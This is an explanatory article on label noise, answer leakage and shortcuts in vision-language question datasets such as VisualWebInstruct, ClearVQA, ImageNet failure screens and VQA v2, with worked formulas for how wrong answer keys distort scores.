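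Even so, PaLM 2, a language model that received only the question, got 19.7% right, while PaLI, a vision-language model that also received the photo, got 13.0%. PaLM 2 had probably learned more facts. Its score rose to 31.0% when the team supplied the subject's name and to 78.4% when they supplied the whole Wikipedia article. For this model, identifying the subject added about 11 points and having the facts added another 47, so a low score on Encyclopedic-VQA may have little to do with vision.

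Models do less well on InfoSeek from text alone. An earlier PaLM model scored 4.3% on the database questions without images, while the best vision-language model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned scored 22.1%. But on numerical questions about familiar subjects, PaLM scored 11.4% without images, higher than two of the four models that had them. Chen and colleagues designed InfoSeek partly in response to ViQuAE, an older set that added photos to trivia questions. One of its questions is who betrayed "him" for 30 pieces of silver, which many readers can answer without a picture of Jesus. PaLM scored 31.5% on ViQuAE without images, 9 points higher than the best published system with them.

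InfoSeek also kept some subjects out of its training data so that memorised facts about them would not help in the test. In Encyclopedic-VQA, about 83% of the test subjects also appear in training, though with different photos.

### The visual shortcut

InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA are both still in use; *Learning to Search* (2026), for example, tests a question-answering agent on them. Many systems for these questions begin by searching for the right Wikipedia article. In *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (November 2025), Lee, Jung and colleagues reported a shortcut in that step. They trained a search system on the photos without the questions. On Encyclopedic-VQA, its recall, the share of searches that return the right article among the top results, was still nearly 90% of the normal system's.

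The shortcut exists because the builders gave every triple a photo of the subject of the article that contains the answer, and the search system stores a picture of the same subject with that article. The system can find an article about a railway station by matching one picture of the station to another, without using the question.

A system still needs the question to pick the right fact from the article, so this isn't answer leakage. It isn't obviously a defect either, since people who photograph a church usually want to know about that church, and Lee and colleagues accept that the older datasets pose a sensible task. Their result matters if someone takes good search results as proof that a system combines information from the photo and the question.

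To test for that combination, they built RETINA, in which each photo shows something related to the article's subject. One example pairs a photo of Scammonden Reservoir with the question of which cycling path crosses its dam. The answer is in the article about the Pennine Cycleway. MuKA, one of the best search systems, put the right article in its top five for 64.9% of questions in Encyclopedic-VQA. In RETINA, it did so for 20.8% of questions when the articles had appeared in training and 8.6% when they hadn't. A new system that stores pictures of related things with each article reached 43.2% and 36.9%.

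A language model wrote the RETINA questions, and people then checked a sample. They found 98.4% factually valid, but only 29.16% also had a single right answer and needed both the photo and the text. About three quarters of the rejected questions had several right answers, such as one asking for a plant that grows both in "this state" and in Florida. Another 21% could be answered without the photo. Lee and colleagues built the 2,000-question test only from questions that passed the stricter check, and kept the others for training.

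### Mining homework sites

Homework and exam websites already have questions, often with a diagram, so dataset builders don't have to write any. For VisualWebInstruct, Jia and colleagues found such pages by searching with pictures instead of words. They started with about 30,000 images from a study website, on subjects such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and accounting. For each image, Google's image search returned the addresses of about 60 pages with similar pictures, or 1.7 million addresses in total. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable sites, such as video platforms, 758,490 addresses remained.

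A program reduced each page to its text and images and kept the structure that links them. Gemini 1.5 Flash then extracted any questions, along with their images and solutions. In a second pass, the same model checked whether each question made sense and whether its images were clear and relevant. GPT-4o wrote new answers to the questions that passed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared these with the websites' answers.

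| After this stage | Question-answer pairs | Pairs with an image | Unique questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 421,320 | 248,643 | 421,320 |
| Quality check | 361,015 | 159,059 | 361,015 |
| New answers from GPT-4o | 1,041,598 | 407,218 | 257,201 |
| Comparison with web answers | 906,160 | 347,313 | 257,201 |

The quality check removed 60,305 pairs, but the number of pairs with an image fell by 89,584. At least 29,000 questions therefore lost their images and stayed in the set as text. This does no harm if the image was a logo or a decoration, but if it was a blurred diagram that the question depends on, nobody can answer the question properly from the text alone.

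The jump to over a million pairs came from keeping several answers to the same question. In the final set, each question appears about 3.5 times on average. Only 38% of the pairs have an image, and 62.5% of the set is mathematics.

### Answers supplied by agreement

More than half of the extracted questions had no answer, either because the website didn't give one or because visitors needed a membership or had to click a button to see it. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o answer every question four times and then judge whether its answers agreed. They kept a question and its agreeing answers if more than half of the answers agreed, and dropped the other 29% of questions.

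This works well if the model's mistakes are random. Suppose that GPT-4o has a probability p of being right each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that at least three of four answers are right is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

which is 0.65 for p = 0.7. If all the wrong answers are the same, the chance that at least three are wrong is only 0.08. The filter then keeps about 74% of the questions, and about 89% of those have the right answer, up from 70% without the filter.

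A model that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand it again. If GPT-4o always gets 70% of the questions right and gives the same wrong answer each time to the other 30%, a filter that checks whether its answers agree will keep every question, and 30% of the answer keys will be wrong. This kind of error is easy to make with diagrams, since a model that misreads an angle once may misread it four times.

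*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises several results on such errors. They don't become rarer as models grow. A method that looks for disagreement between samples scores 0.88 at distinguishing other errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. In a 2026 study by Ding, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, even when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

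Majority voting can even lower accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote over many attempts will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and 65.7% for another.

These figures come from hard questions without images, and GPT-4o probably does much better on ordinary homework. The error rate in VisualWebInstruct may be far below 48%, but the agreement between GPT-4o's answers doesn't measure it. Answers from a different model would help only insofar as the two models make different mistakes.

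For some questions, Jia and colleagues could also use the answer from the website. If it agreed with GPT-4o's answer, they kept GPT-4o's version, which made the set's style more uniform. If the two conflicted, they kept the web answer. This is a sensible default because the web answer often comes from educational material and GPT-4o may have made the same mistake several times. But websites contain mistakes too, and Gemini could have copied the solution to a neighbouring problem.

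The order of the steps also affects which questions are kept. Questions on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers were removed before Gemini compared the answers, even if the website had a good solution. The rule can therefore correct the answer to a question that GPT-4o consistently gets wrong, but it can't recover questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which may be the ones a model would learn most from. When there is no web answer, agreement among GPT-4o's answers is the only check on the answer key.

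### What the web questions did for test scores

VisualWebInstruct still improved the models trained on it. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two models and averaged each one's scores over seven tests of reasoning and general visual understanding. LLaVA-OV-mid's average rose from 26.3 to 38.1, and MAmmoTH-VL's rose from 45.4 to 49.0. The researchers also tried mixing in about 100,000 examples from LLaVA-CoT, an existing set of visual problems with step-by-step solutions.

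MMMU-Pro, one of the seven tests, comes in two main formats. In one, the model receives the question as text along with its images. In the other, the question itself is part of the image, as in a screenshot. These are the results for MAmmoTH-VL:

| Further training data | Average of seven tests | MMMU-Pro, question as text | MMMU-Pro, question in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 34.8 | 25.3 |
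| LLaVA-CoT | 45.9 | 35.2 | 24.6 |
| VisualWebInstruct | 49.0 | 38.6 | 29.0 |
| Both | 50.4 | 40.7 | 26.3 |

The final model, trained on both sets, scored 40.7% with the question as text and 26.3% with the question in the image. This gap of 14 points is wider than GPT-4o's, which was about 4 points, and those of three open models of similar size, which were between 8 and 10. The web questions may have taught the model to reason from text and done little for its use of images, especially as most of them have no image.

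The other rows don't support this. VisualWebInstruct alone raised both scores by nearly the same amount, 3.8 and 3.7 points. Adding LLaVA-CoT widened the gap, because it raised the text score further but lowered the score on the other format by 2.7 points. The two formats also differ in more than how much they depend on the picture. When the question is inside the image, the model has to read all of its text and up to ten options there, so it may lose points just because the print is small.

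The equal gains don't prove that the model got better at using diagrams either. Getting better at mathematics would raise both scores, and a model can learn mathematics from text. Training another copy on just the 62% of VisualWebInstruct that has no images would show how much of the improvement depends on the images.

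## Wrong, ambiguous and unanswerable items

Label noise refers to answer keys that are false, ambiguous or impossible to establish from the image. For example, if GPT-4o misreads a diagram in the same way four times, the homework question about that diagram ends up with a wrong answer key. At least six kinds of label noise occur in real datasets. They come from different steps in making an image-question-answer triple, so a check that catches one kind can miss another.

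### Six kinds of noise and their causes

A false key is a recorded answer that contradicts the image. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from existing annotations of COCO and GQA photos. One annotation records a sandwich where the photo shows a plate of chicken, and the program copied the mistake into the answer key. Missing annotations can also produce false keys. If nobody marked the fork in a photo, a program that looks for absent objects may generate the question "Is there a fork?" with the answer "no". Language models add false keys when they guess at a detail or get a problem wrong.

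Some questions have several valid answers, but the dataset counts only one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives an example from VQA2.0, where ten people answered the question "What is this man doing?" Two of them wrote "dissecting worm", which is the official answer. Two others wrote "looking at something", and the rest gave answers such as "examining" and "fixing something". The problem comes from reducing ten answers to one, not from automatic generation, since people wrote both the question and the answers. A language model that takes a single answer from a caption creates the same problem and leaves no record of the alternatives.

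The third kind is an unclear referent. Sarch and colleagues found an example while filtering the training data for Vero. The question is what year "the place in this image" was created, and the answer key is 1832. The photo shows a cemetery with gravestones, Celtic crosses, a round tower and a statue of an angel, any of which could have its own date. The vague wording probably came from a program that replaced a name with a general term, as Encyclopedic-VQA did with its churches.

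Sometimes the image shows the right thing but not in enough detail to give the expected answer. Another item that Sarch and colleagues removed asks what proportion of a pie chart belongs to virtual and augmented reality. The expected answer is 20.76%, but the chart shows no percentages. A careful reader could say "about a fifth". The last two digits presumably came from the data behind the chart, which the person or program answering the question doesn't have.

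Other questions ask for facts that aren't in the image. One asks which collection a painted portrait belongs to, and the answer key names museum collections in Germany. As with the museum catalogues, the record contained information that the photo didn't. Sarch and colleagues removed such questions from most of their training data but allowed them in the part meant to teach knowledge and recognition. A triple that is noise in a test of perception can therefore still be a fair question in a test of knowledge.

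A question can be attached to the wrong image. For example, a microscope picture of chromosomes came with the question "What is the country of citizenship of the subject of this image?" Country of citizenship is a standard Wikidata field, so a template probably produced the question for a person's entry and a later step paired it with a picture that doesn't show that person. Web extraction can cause the same fault by matching a question to a figure next to the correct one.

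### What a filter can catch

Sarch and colleagues found these last four examples with a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which checked each image and question for five problems: an irrelevant image, a vague question, a language other than English, no single answer that anyone could verify from the image, and a demand for more numerical precision than the image supports. They removed any item with at least one of these problems.

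This filter did not receive the answer key, so it could not detect wrong answers. A second model received the answers but not the images, so it would also have missed the sandwich error. It could reject obviously impossible answers, such as a correlation of 1.215 or a mass in centimetres. It also rejected some answers that may have been correct, such as "isosceles triangle", because the scoring program could not reliably compare them with a model's wording.

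The main protection against ordinary wrong answer keys was a manual check of about 50 examples from each candidate dataset, with a limit of 5% errors. This allows at most two errors in a sample of 50. A dataset with 10% wrong keys would pass this check about one time in nine.

### When the ambiguous questions aren't ambiguous

Ambiguity is particularly hard to judge from the text alone because it depends on the photo. "What color is her hair?" is clear if the photo shows one woman but ambiguous if it shows three.

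To create ClearVQA, a dataset for teaching models to ask for clarification, a language model removed or blurred some of the information in clear questions about photos. A question about a particular man's hat might become one about "his hat". The new questions were then treated as ambiguous.

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) wanted to use these questions in *AMBISTEER* to study how models respond to ambiguity, but noticed that many were clear. They had a computational linguistics student compare all 1,928 questions in the relevant part of the dataset with their images.

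| Label | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 995 | 51.6% | What color is her hair? |
| Not ambiguous | 633 | 32.8% | What is written on his hat? |
| Uncertain | 114 | 5.9% | What is sticking out from the side? |
| Poor quality | 186 | 9.6% | Who was responsible for this toy version? |

Only about half of the questions in this dataset of supposedly ambiguous questions were actually ambiguous. If a test gives credit only for asking for clarification, a model that correctly reads the writing on the only hat in view would lose the point.

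The exact shares are uncertain because they rest on one student's judgement. The student could also see the original question and its answer, which may have made some vague questions seem clearer than they were. But a third of the dataset is too much for borderline cases to explain. Removing words from a question makes it less specific, and only the image determines whether it is still specific enough.

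### How noise changes a score

Wrong answer keys can lower or raise a model's score. Suppose a test has four options per question and 10% of its keys are wrong. Suppose also that a model's true accuracy is 90% and its mistakes are independent of the errors in the key.

On the questions with correct answer keys, the model earns 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of total points. On the others, it usually gives the true answer and is marked wrong. It scores there only if it picks the same wrong option as the key, which adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3 percentage points. Its total is about 81%, nine percentage points below its true accuracy.

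A second model is equally accurate on the questions with correct keys, but gives the key's wrong answer on all the questions with wrong keys. It scores 91%, the same 81% plus the full 10% from the wrong keys. Its true accuracy is 81%, because its answers to that 10% are all wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes its own mistakes | 90% | 81.3% |
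| Repeats the key's mistakes | 81% | 91% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% |

The model that repeats the key's mistakes comes first, ahead even of the one that makes none. In general, wrong keys change a score by

score − true accuracy = e(r − t)

where e is the share of questions with wrong keys, r is the share of those questions on which the model gives the key's answer, and t is the share on which it gives the true answer. A random guesser gives both equally often, so the noise makes no difference to it. As models improve, t tends to rise and wrong keys cost them more. *JAMMEval* (2026), a project to clean up Japanese test sets, found both ambiguous questions and incorrect answers in them, and warns that incorrect answers push scores below their true value in this way. The formula also gives a limit: with 10% wrong keys, the score can't be off by more than 10 points in either direction.

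Errors in the answer key raise a model's score only if the model repeats them more often than it avoids them. This is unlikely if a careless annotator made the errors at random, but much more likely if the key came from the same model or one with similar training, because both may misread the same diagram. GPT-5 helped write and check CaptionQA, so its score on that benchmark carries some of this risk.

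Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions. When two of the models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The figure fell to 26% or 27% when the team shuffled the answers between questions. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys, because two models that both give the true answer to such a question are counted as sharing a mistake. Even so, the errors in a key written by one model probably aren't independent of another model's errors.

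Ambiguous items can also raise scores. A model that has learned from thousands of captions how often owners write "park" may be marked correct on the frisbee photo without getting any more information from the image.

### Why the hardest questions are often faulty

When models do too well on a test, builders often make a harder one by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen. It also collects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

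To measure this, Guo used ImageNet, a collection of photos each given one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog, which serves as the answer key. Its 50,000 validation images are useful here because people have relabelled them twice. In the newer relabelling, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object, and Guo counted the original label as wrong if nothing in the boxes matched it. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo then ran 66 image classifiers (programs that choose a label for a photo) and collected the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of the images whose original label could be clearly judged right or wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

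The link between the two percentages is

θ = πc / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that survive the screen, π is the share of wrong labels overall, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. Leaving out the images whose relabelling was uncertain, Guo's figures give these counts:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | All |
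|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 5,410 | 43,502 | 48,912 |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | about 1,120 | about 710 | 1,833 |
| Share that survives | 20.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

Putting these into the formula gives 11.1% × 20.7% / 3.7%, or 61% using the unrounded figures. Wrongly labelled images are about 13 times as likely to survive as correctly labelled ones, because an image drops out when any classifier's answer matches its label, and a classifier matches a wrong label only by making the same mistake.

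Still, nearly four fifths of the wrongly labelled images dropped out. For each of them, at least one classifier chose the dataset's wrong label. These classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels, so some may have learned the same patterns of mislabelling.

Of the surviving photos, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were what a test builder would want, which is a correctly labelled photo of a single object in which no classifier named anything present.

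The exact figures depend on who does the relabelling. In the older relabelling, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, rising to 69% among the images left after the screen. The two relabellings differ on whether the label is right for 14% of images, but in both, the screen greatly increases the share of errors.

Milder screens raise the share of wrong labels less. When Guo kept only the images that one standard classifier misclassified, a quarter of the set remained, and 28% of those images had wrong labels. Each time the number of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. Guo used this pattern to fit a curve that predicts the label error rate from the fraction of images kept. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for two families of classifiers not used in the fit.

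The formula also applies to filters with another purpose. PMC-VQA's filter for questions that don't need the image removed 43% of all questions. Suppose that 10% of the keys were wrong before filtering, and that the text-only model could match a wrong key only by guessing, with about a one in ten chance. Then 90% of the questions with wrong keys would survive, compared with 57% of all questions, and the share of wrong keys would rise to 10% × 90% / 57%, or about 16%. The increase would be smaller if the model could reach some of the wrong answers through common sense. A filter that makes questions depend more on the image can therefore raise the share of wrong keys, unless another step checks them.

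### The same effect in questions about images

Guo repeated the test with six vision-language models on 50,000 questions from VQA2.0. Nobody has relabelled this dataset in the same way, so Guo relied on disagreement between its annotators, counting an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators had given it. By this measure, 19% of the questions had disputed answers. The share rose to a median of 44% among questions that one model failed, and to 66% among those that all six failed. The ImageNet curve predicted the shares for failed questions with an average error of 1.6 percentage points.

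A disputed answer may still be correct, since the man in the photo may well be dissecting a worm. Models can also be expected to miss an answer that most people didn't give either. The result is good evidence that failure screens collect questions without a clear answer, but it doesn't show how many official answers are false. Answers are disputed for 0.2% of yes/no questions and 34% of questions that ask for neither a number nor yes or no. Guo also required an exact match with the official answer. Under VQA's own, more lenient scoring, the curve's average error was 7.9 points.

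Qi and Wang provide more direct evidence of wrong answer keys. One of them inspected 100 of the question pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B was marked as failing. The model was clearly at fault in 45, the recorded answer was wrong in 37, and the other 18 were ambiguous. Three other models then answered the questions from the images without seeing the recorded answers. In a sample of pairs, their majority agreed with the answer keys for 88.7% of those Qwen had passed and 45.6% of those it had failed.

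That panel rejected 36 of the 37 pairs with wrong answer keys, but it also rejected a third of the model's genuine mistakes, which Qi and Wang wanted to keep. They had used the same 100 pairs to adjust the panel, so it may do worse on others. In a sample of 100 pairs prepared for training after the check, 5% of the answers were still factually wrong.

Questions that many models get wrong are also a good place to look for errors. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 30 models whether particular objects were in photos. They had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the questions on which at least 27 disagreed with the answer key, and dropped the 835 it flagged. In MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions where every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the key. They treat these as candidates for human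 review, since models can share a mistake. The candidates were most common in perception questions, making up 14.4% of those on fine detail, and least common in mathematics and reasoning.

### Where the predictions fail

Guo's curve predicts well the share of wrong labels among the images that some published screens keep. One rule used to build ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images, keeps only images that four models all get wrong. When the same rule was applied to the relabelled ImageNet photos, 41.4% of the photos it kept had wrong labels, and the curve predicted 41.5%.

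The prediction was far too high for the rule behind ImageNet-A, at 60.4% wrong labels when the real figure was 24.1%. That rule let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 labels, so it could not confuse an object with anything in the other 800. Fewer images passed the screen as a result, but the screen was no better at separating hard images from mislabelled ones. With all 1,000 labels allowed, the prediction was within 4 percentage points of the real figure.

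The curve underestimated label errors on other sets of images. Among the images in ImageNet-V2, a newer collection, that all 66 classifiers missed, it predicted that 46% were mislabelled, but the real figure was 67%. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong, but the strictest screens left between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. Good classifiers hardly ever miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so label errors make up much of what they appear to get wrong. The same could happen with any test that strong models have nearly solved. On ImageNet, wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66.

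A published test can also be much cleaner than its screen suggests. Guo expected many disputed answers in AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models, but found that 10.5% were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA2.0. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to further annotators and kept it only if at least two judged it valid. ImageNet-A's builders also had people select clear photos of single objects after the screen. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample of the published images, about the same rate as in ordinary ImageNet.

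ImageNet-Hard, another set built from model failures, is less clean. Of its images that came from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label. On the images that contain at least one of the 1,000 classes, correcting the labels raised the best classifier's score by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because marking errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. About 9% of answers went from wrong to right, and about 8% went from right to wrong because the classifier had received credit for naming objects that weren't there.

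A hard test stays hard after its labels are checked. From the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed, Guo kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and no other ImageNet class. A separate group of 36 classifiers averaged 22% accuracy before this filtering and 44% after it, still far below their 79% on the full validation set.

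## Questions that give away their answers

A question can have a correct, unambiguous answer and still be a poor test of vision if a model can find that answer without the image. *Answer leakage* is information in the question, the options or patterns in the dataset that lets a model do this. The question may assume its own answer. The wrong options may contradict the question, or differ from the right one in length or style. One answer may be so common that it is nearly always a good guess. A model may also know the answer from elsewhere, as with the height of a standard refrigerator, though it is debatable whether that counts as leakage.

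### Wording that rules out options

One question in MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual abilities, asks what a dog's "jumping and playing Frisbee" indicates about its well-being. The four options are that the dog is in a professional frisbee competition, is getting physical activity that promotes its health and well-being, is trying to catch a bird, or is bored and looking for something to do. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, point out that the wording rules out the bird and boredom options by stating that the dog is playing with a frisbee.

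Of the two options left, only one mentions well-being, so most readers could choose correctly without the photo.

Schmalfuss and colleagues changed the question to "Based on the image, what does the dog do?" The new wording doesn't mention the frisbee, so a model needs the photo to answer. But it also no longer asks for an inference about the dog's health, so the rewording changed what the question tests. The team found the problem while cleaning 382 MMBench questions by hand for a study of how rephrased prompts affect models. Cleaning by hand is not feasible for a training set of several million questions.

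### Options that stand out

The right option is often longer than the others because writers add qualifications to make it strictly true and have no reason to qualify the wrong ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured how much such cues help on six sets of medical questions with images. Averaged over 13 model configurations, accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. Some of these questions come from medical journals, so automatic generation isn't the only source of options that give away the answer.

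The team then took 306 questions whose correct option was longer or more specific than all the others, and had GPT-5.4 edit the options to remove the difference. The image, question and answer key stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 6.6 points. In another 101 questions, the distractors contained words like "always" and "never", which make a statement easy to reject. Removing those words lowered the models' accuracy by 3.5 points.

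Wang and colleagues checked which options the models switched to after the length edits. The models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, so the edits didn't just make the questions more confusing overall. But a longer wrong option may also be more believable, which would lower scores for a legitimate reason. This check can't separate that effect from the effect of length itself.

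Caption-matching tests allow a cleaner measurement. In most of them, a model has to choose between a true and a false caption for an image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 caption-matching tests. In many, a person wrote the true caption and a rule or a language model produced the false one. One rule turned a caption about a boy playing in the park into "The park is playing in the boy."

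The team gave only the captions to LLaMA2-13B, a text-only language model, and took whichever caption it found more probable as its choice. For a caption C made up of the words c₁ to cₙ, the log-probability is

log P(C) = Σ log p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

No term in the sum is above zero, so extra words tend to lower the total and the method favours short captions. It was right 93.6% of the time on one part of a test called SugarCREPE, where the false captions are true ones with an attribute added. CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, scored 68.2% with the images. Dividing the sum by the caption's length lowered LLaMA's accuracy to 51.6%, about chance, so it had succeeded almost entirely because the false captions were longer.

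SugarCREPE had already used language models to filter out false captions that were easy to spot. One of those filter models scores 52.7% on the finished test, close to the 50% chance level. But a closely related model scores 68.5%, and a different one, Flan-T5-XL, scores 79.5%. Filtering with one model removes the cues that model can use but leaves others.

### Why source text invites leaks

Someone who writes a question about a photo normally leaves the answer for the reader to find in the photo. A language model working from a caption is more likely to put the answer in the question, because the caption is its only source for both. If the caption describes a dog catching a frisbee, for example, the obvious way to identify the dog is as "the dog catching the frisbee". That phrase is harmless in a question about the dog's colour, but it gives away the answer to a question about what the dog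 is doing.

Distractors are even harder to write. A person looking at the photo can pick wrong options that are tempting but clearly false, such as the colour of the dog's collar instead of its coat. A language model writing without the photo can't check what else is in it. If its distractors are plausible, some may be true of the image, like the "back garden" in the frisbee example, and the question becomes ambiguous. If they are far-fetched, the model being tested can rule them out without the image. Avoiding label noise therefore tends to create leakage, and vice versa.

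Builders know about some of these risks. *MMOU* (2026), a test of long videos with sound, has a language model write nine distractors from the correct answer and a detailed caption. The model is instructed to keep the options similar in length and style, and to misuse real details from the caption in four of the distractors. This is sensible, but a correct answer written by a person may still stand out, because the model must leave it almost unchanged and write the other nine options itself. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared distractors for text-only questions and found that those from different language models resembled one another but not those written by people.

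Medical image segmentation, where a model has to outline a lesion, provides an extreme case of text derived from the answer. Some models receive a caption along with the image, such as "one small pink circle polyp". In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) found that the word "small" in captions for public colonoscopy sets came from a program that measured the reference outline, which later serves as the answer key. The program wrote "small" if the outline covered less than 8% of the image.

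The captions help mainly by revealing the lesion's size. On colonoscopy images and chest X-rays, keeping only the words about extent preserved 84% to 98% of the improvement from captions, and calling the polyp a rock did no harm. Nataraj and colleagues also detected the leak without a segmentation model, using a regression on the caption's words alone that explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion area on six of seven test sets. Someone building a question set could run a similar check by trying to predict the answers from the text alone.

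### Common answers and the second VQA dataset

Questions written by people can also give away their answers. The workers who wrote questions for the original VQA dataset could see the photo, so they asked whether there was a clock tower mainly when there was one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that always answering "yes" scores 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a". "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those beginning "How many".

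To make answers harder to guess from the question alone, a dataset needs the same question to have different answers on different images. Making all answers equally common across the dataset is not enough. Suppose half the questions are about clocks and the answer is always "yes", while the other half ask whether a man is standing and the answer is always "no". A model could score 100% without any images, because P(A | Q), the probability of an answer given the question, is still 1 for each correct answer.

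Goyal and colleagues therefore gave workers each question with its answer and 24 photos similar to the original. The workers had to choose a photo for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photo. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the first version.

The table gives the accuracy of a model that received only the questions and of the best model with images.

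| Training data | Test data | Question only | With image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

The models with and without images both lost six or seven points on the balanced test, which is good evidence that the one with images had also been relying on common answers. On yes/no questions, the score of the model with images fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Training on balanced data made images matter more, but a model could still score 43% from the questions alone.

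The pairing was also imperfect. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answers matched the old one, and for 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photo.

Later builders tried other remedies, such as VQA-CP, which rearranged the data so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test. Newer tests still give away some answers, though. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, replaced each image in 23 multiple-choice tests with a random one from the same test. Three open models, voting together, still scored 26 points above the random baseline on GQA and 11 above on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

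They also kept the image and options but swapped in a question from elsewhere. Several tests designed to prevent text-only guessing were still partly answerable this way, presumably because only one option fits anything in the picture. Only four of the 23 tests needed both the image and the question throughout. Two of these four, MME and POPE, ask yes/no questions with opposite answers about the same image, so a model that ignores the question can't get both answers right.

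### Training a model on the test

A blind run can miss patterns that are specific to one test. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, over half the counting questions have the answer "2", but a model can't learn that without exposure to the test.

Brown and colleagues recommend that designers train a model on their own test to look for such patterns before they release the test. They proposed this method, the Test-set Stress-Test, in November 2025. The designer randomly splits the questions into five groups, or folds, and trains a text-only language model on the questions, options and answers in four of them. The model then answers the questions in the fifth. The designer repeats this with a fresh copy of the model until each fold has been held out.

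Each question gets a bias score. For multiple choice, this is the probability the model gave to the right option, and for numerical questions it is partial credit for a close answer. The average over all questions estimates how much of the test a model could solve without images after learning its patterns. Subtracting the same model's score before training leaves the part it learned from the test.

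The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model.

| Test | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

A program generated the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, and these two tests have by far the largest gains. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they appear, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 where it appears.

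An ordinary blind run would not have found this difference. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, both close to chance, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, the small model learned almost nothing from the test's patterns, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, probably from subject knowledge. A benchmark designer therefore needs both an ordinary blind run and one with a model trained on the test's patterns. A text-only model trained on ReXVQA's chest X-ray questions serves a similar purpose.

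Random folds can slightly inflate the method's gain, because questions about the same room may fall on both sides of the split. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench was 17.0 points instead of 17.9, so most of the patterns hold across rooms.

### What 10,000 similar questions taught

Developers don't train on the test's own answers, at least not on purpose, so a properly trained model wouldn't reach 42.7% in exactly this way. But it can still learn the same patterns from legitimate training data if the questions come from the same templates. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them.

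The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). A developer who reported only the first result would seem to have taught the model a great deal about space.

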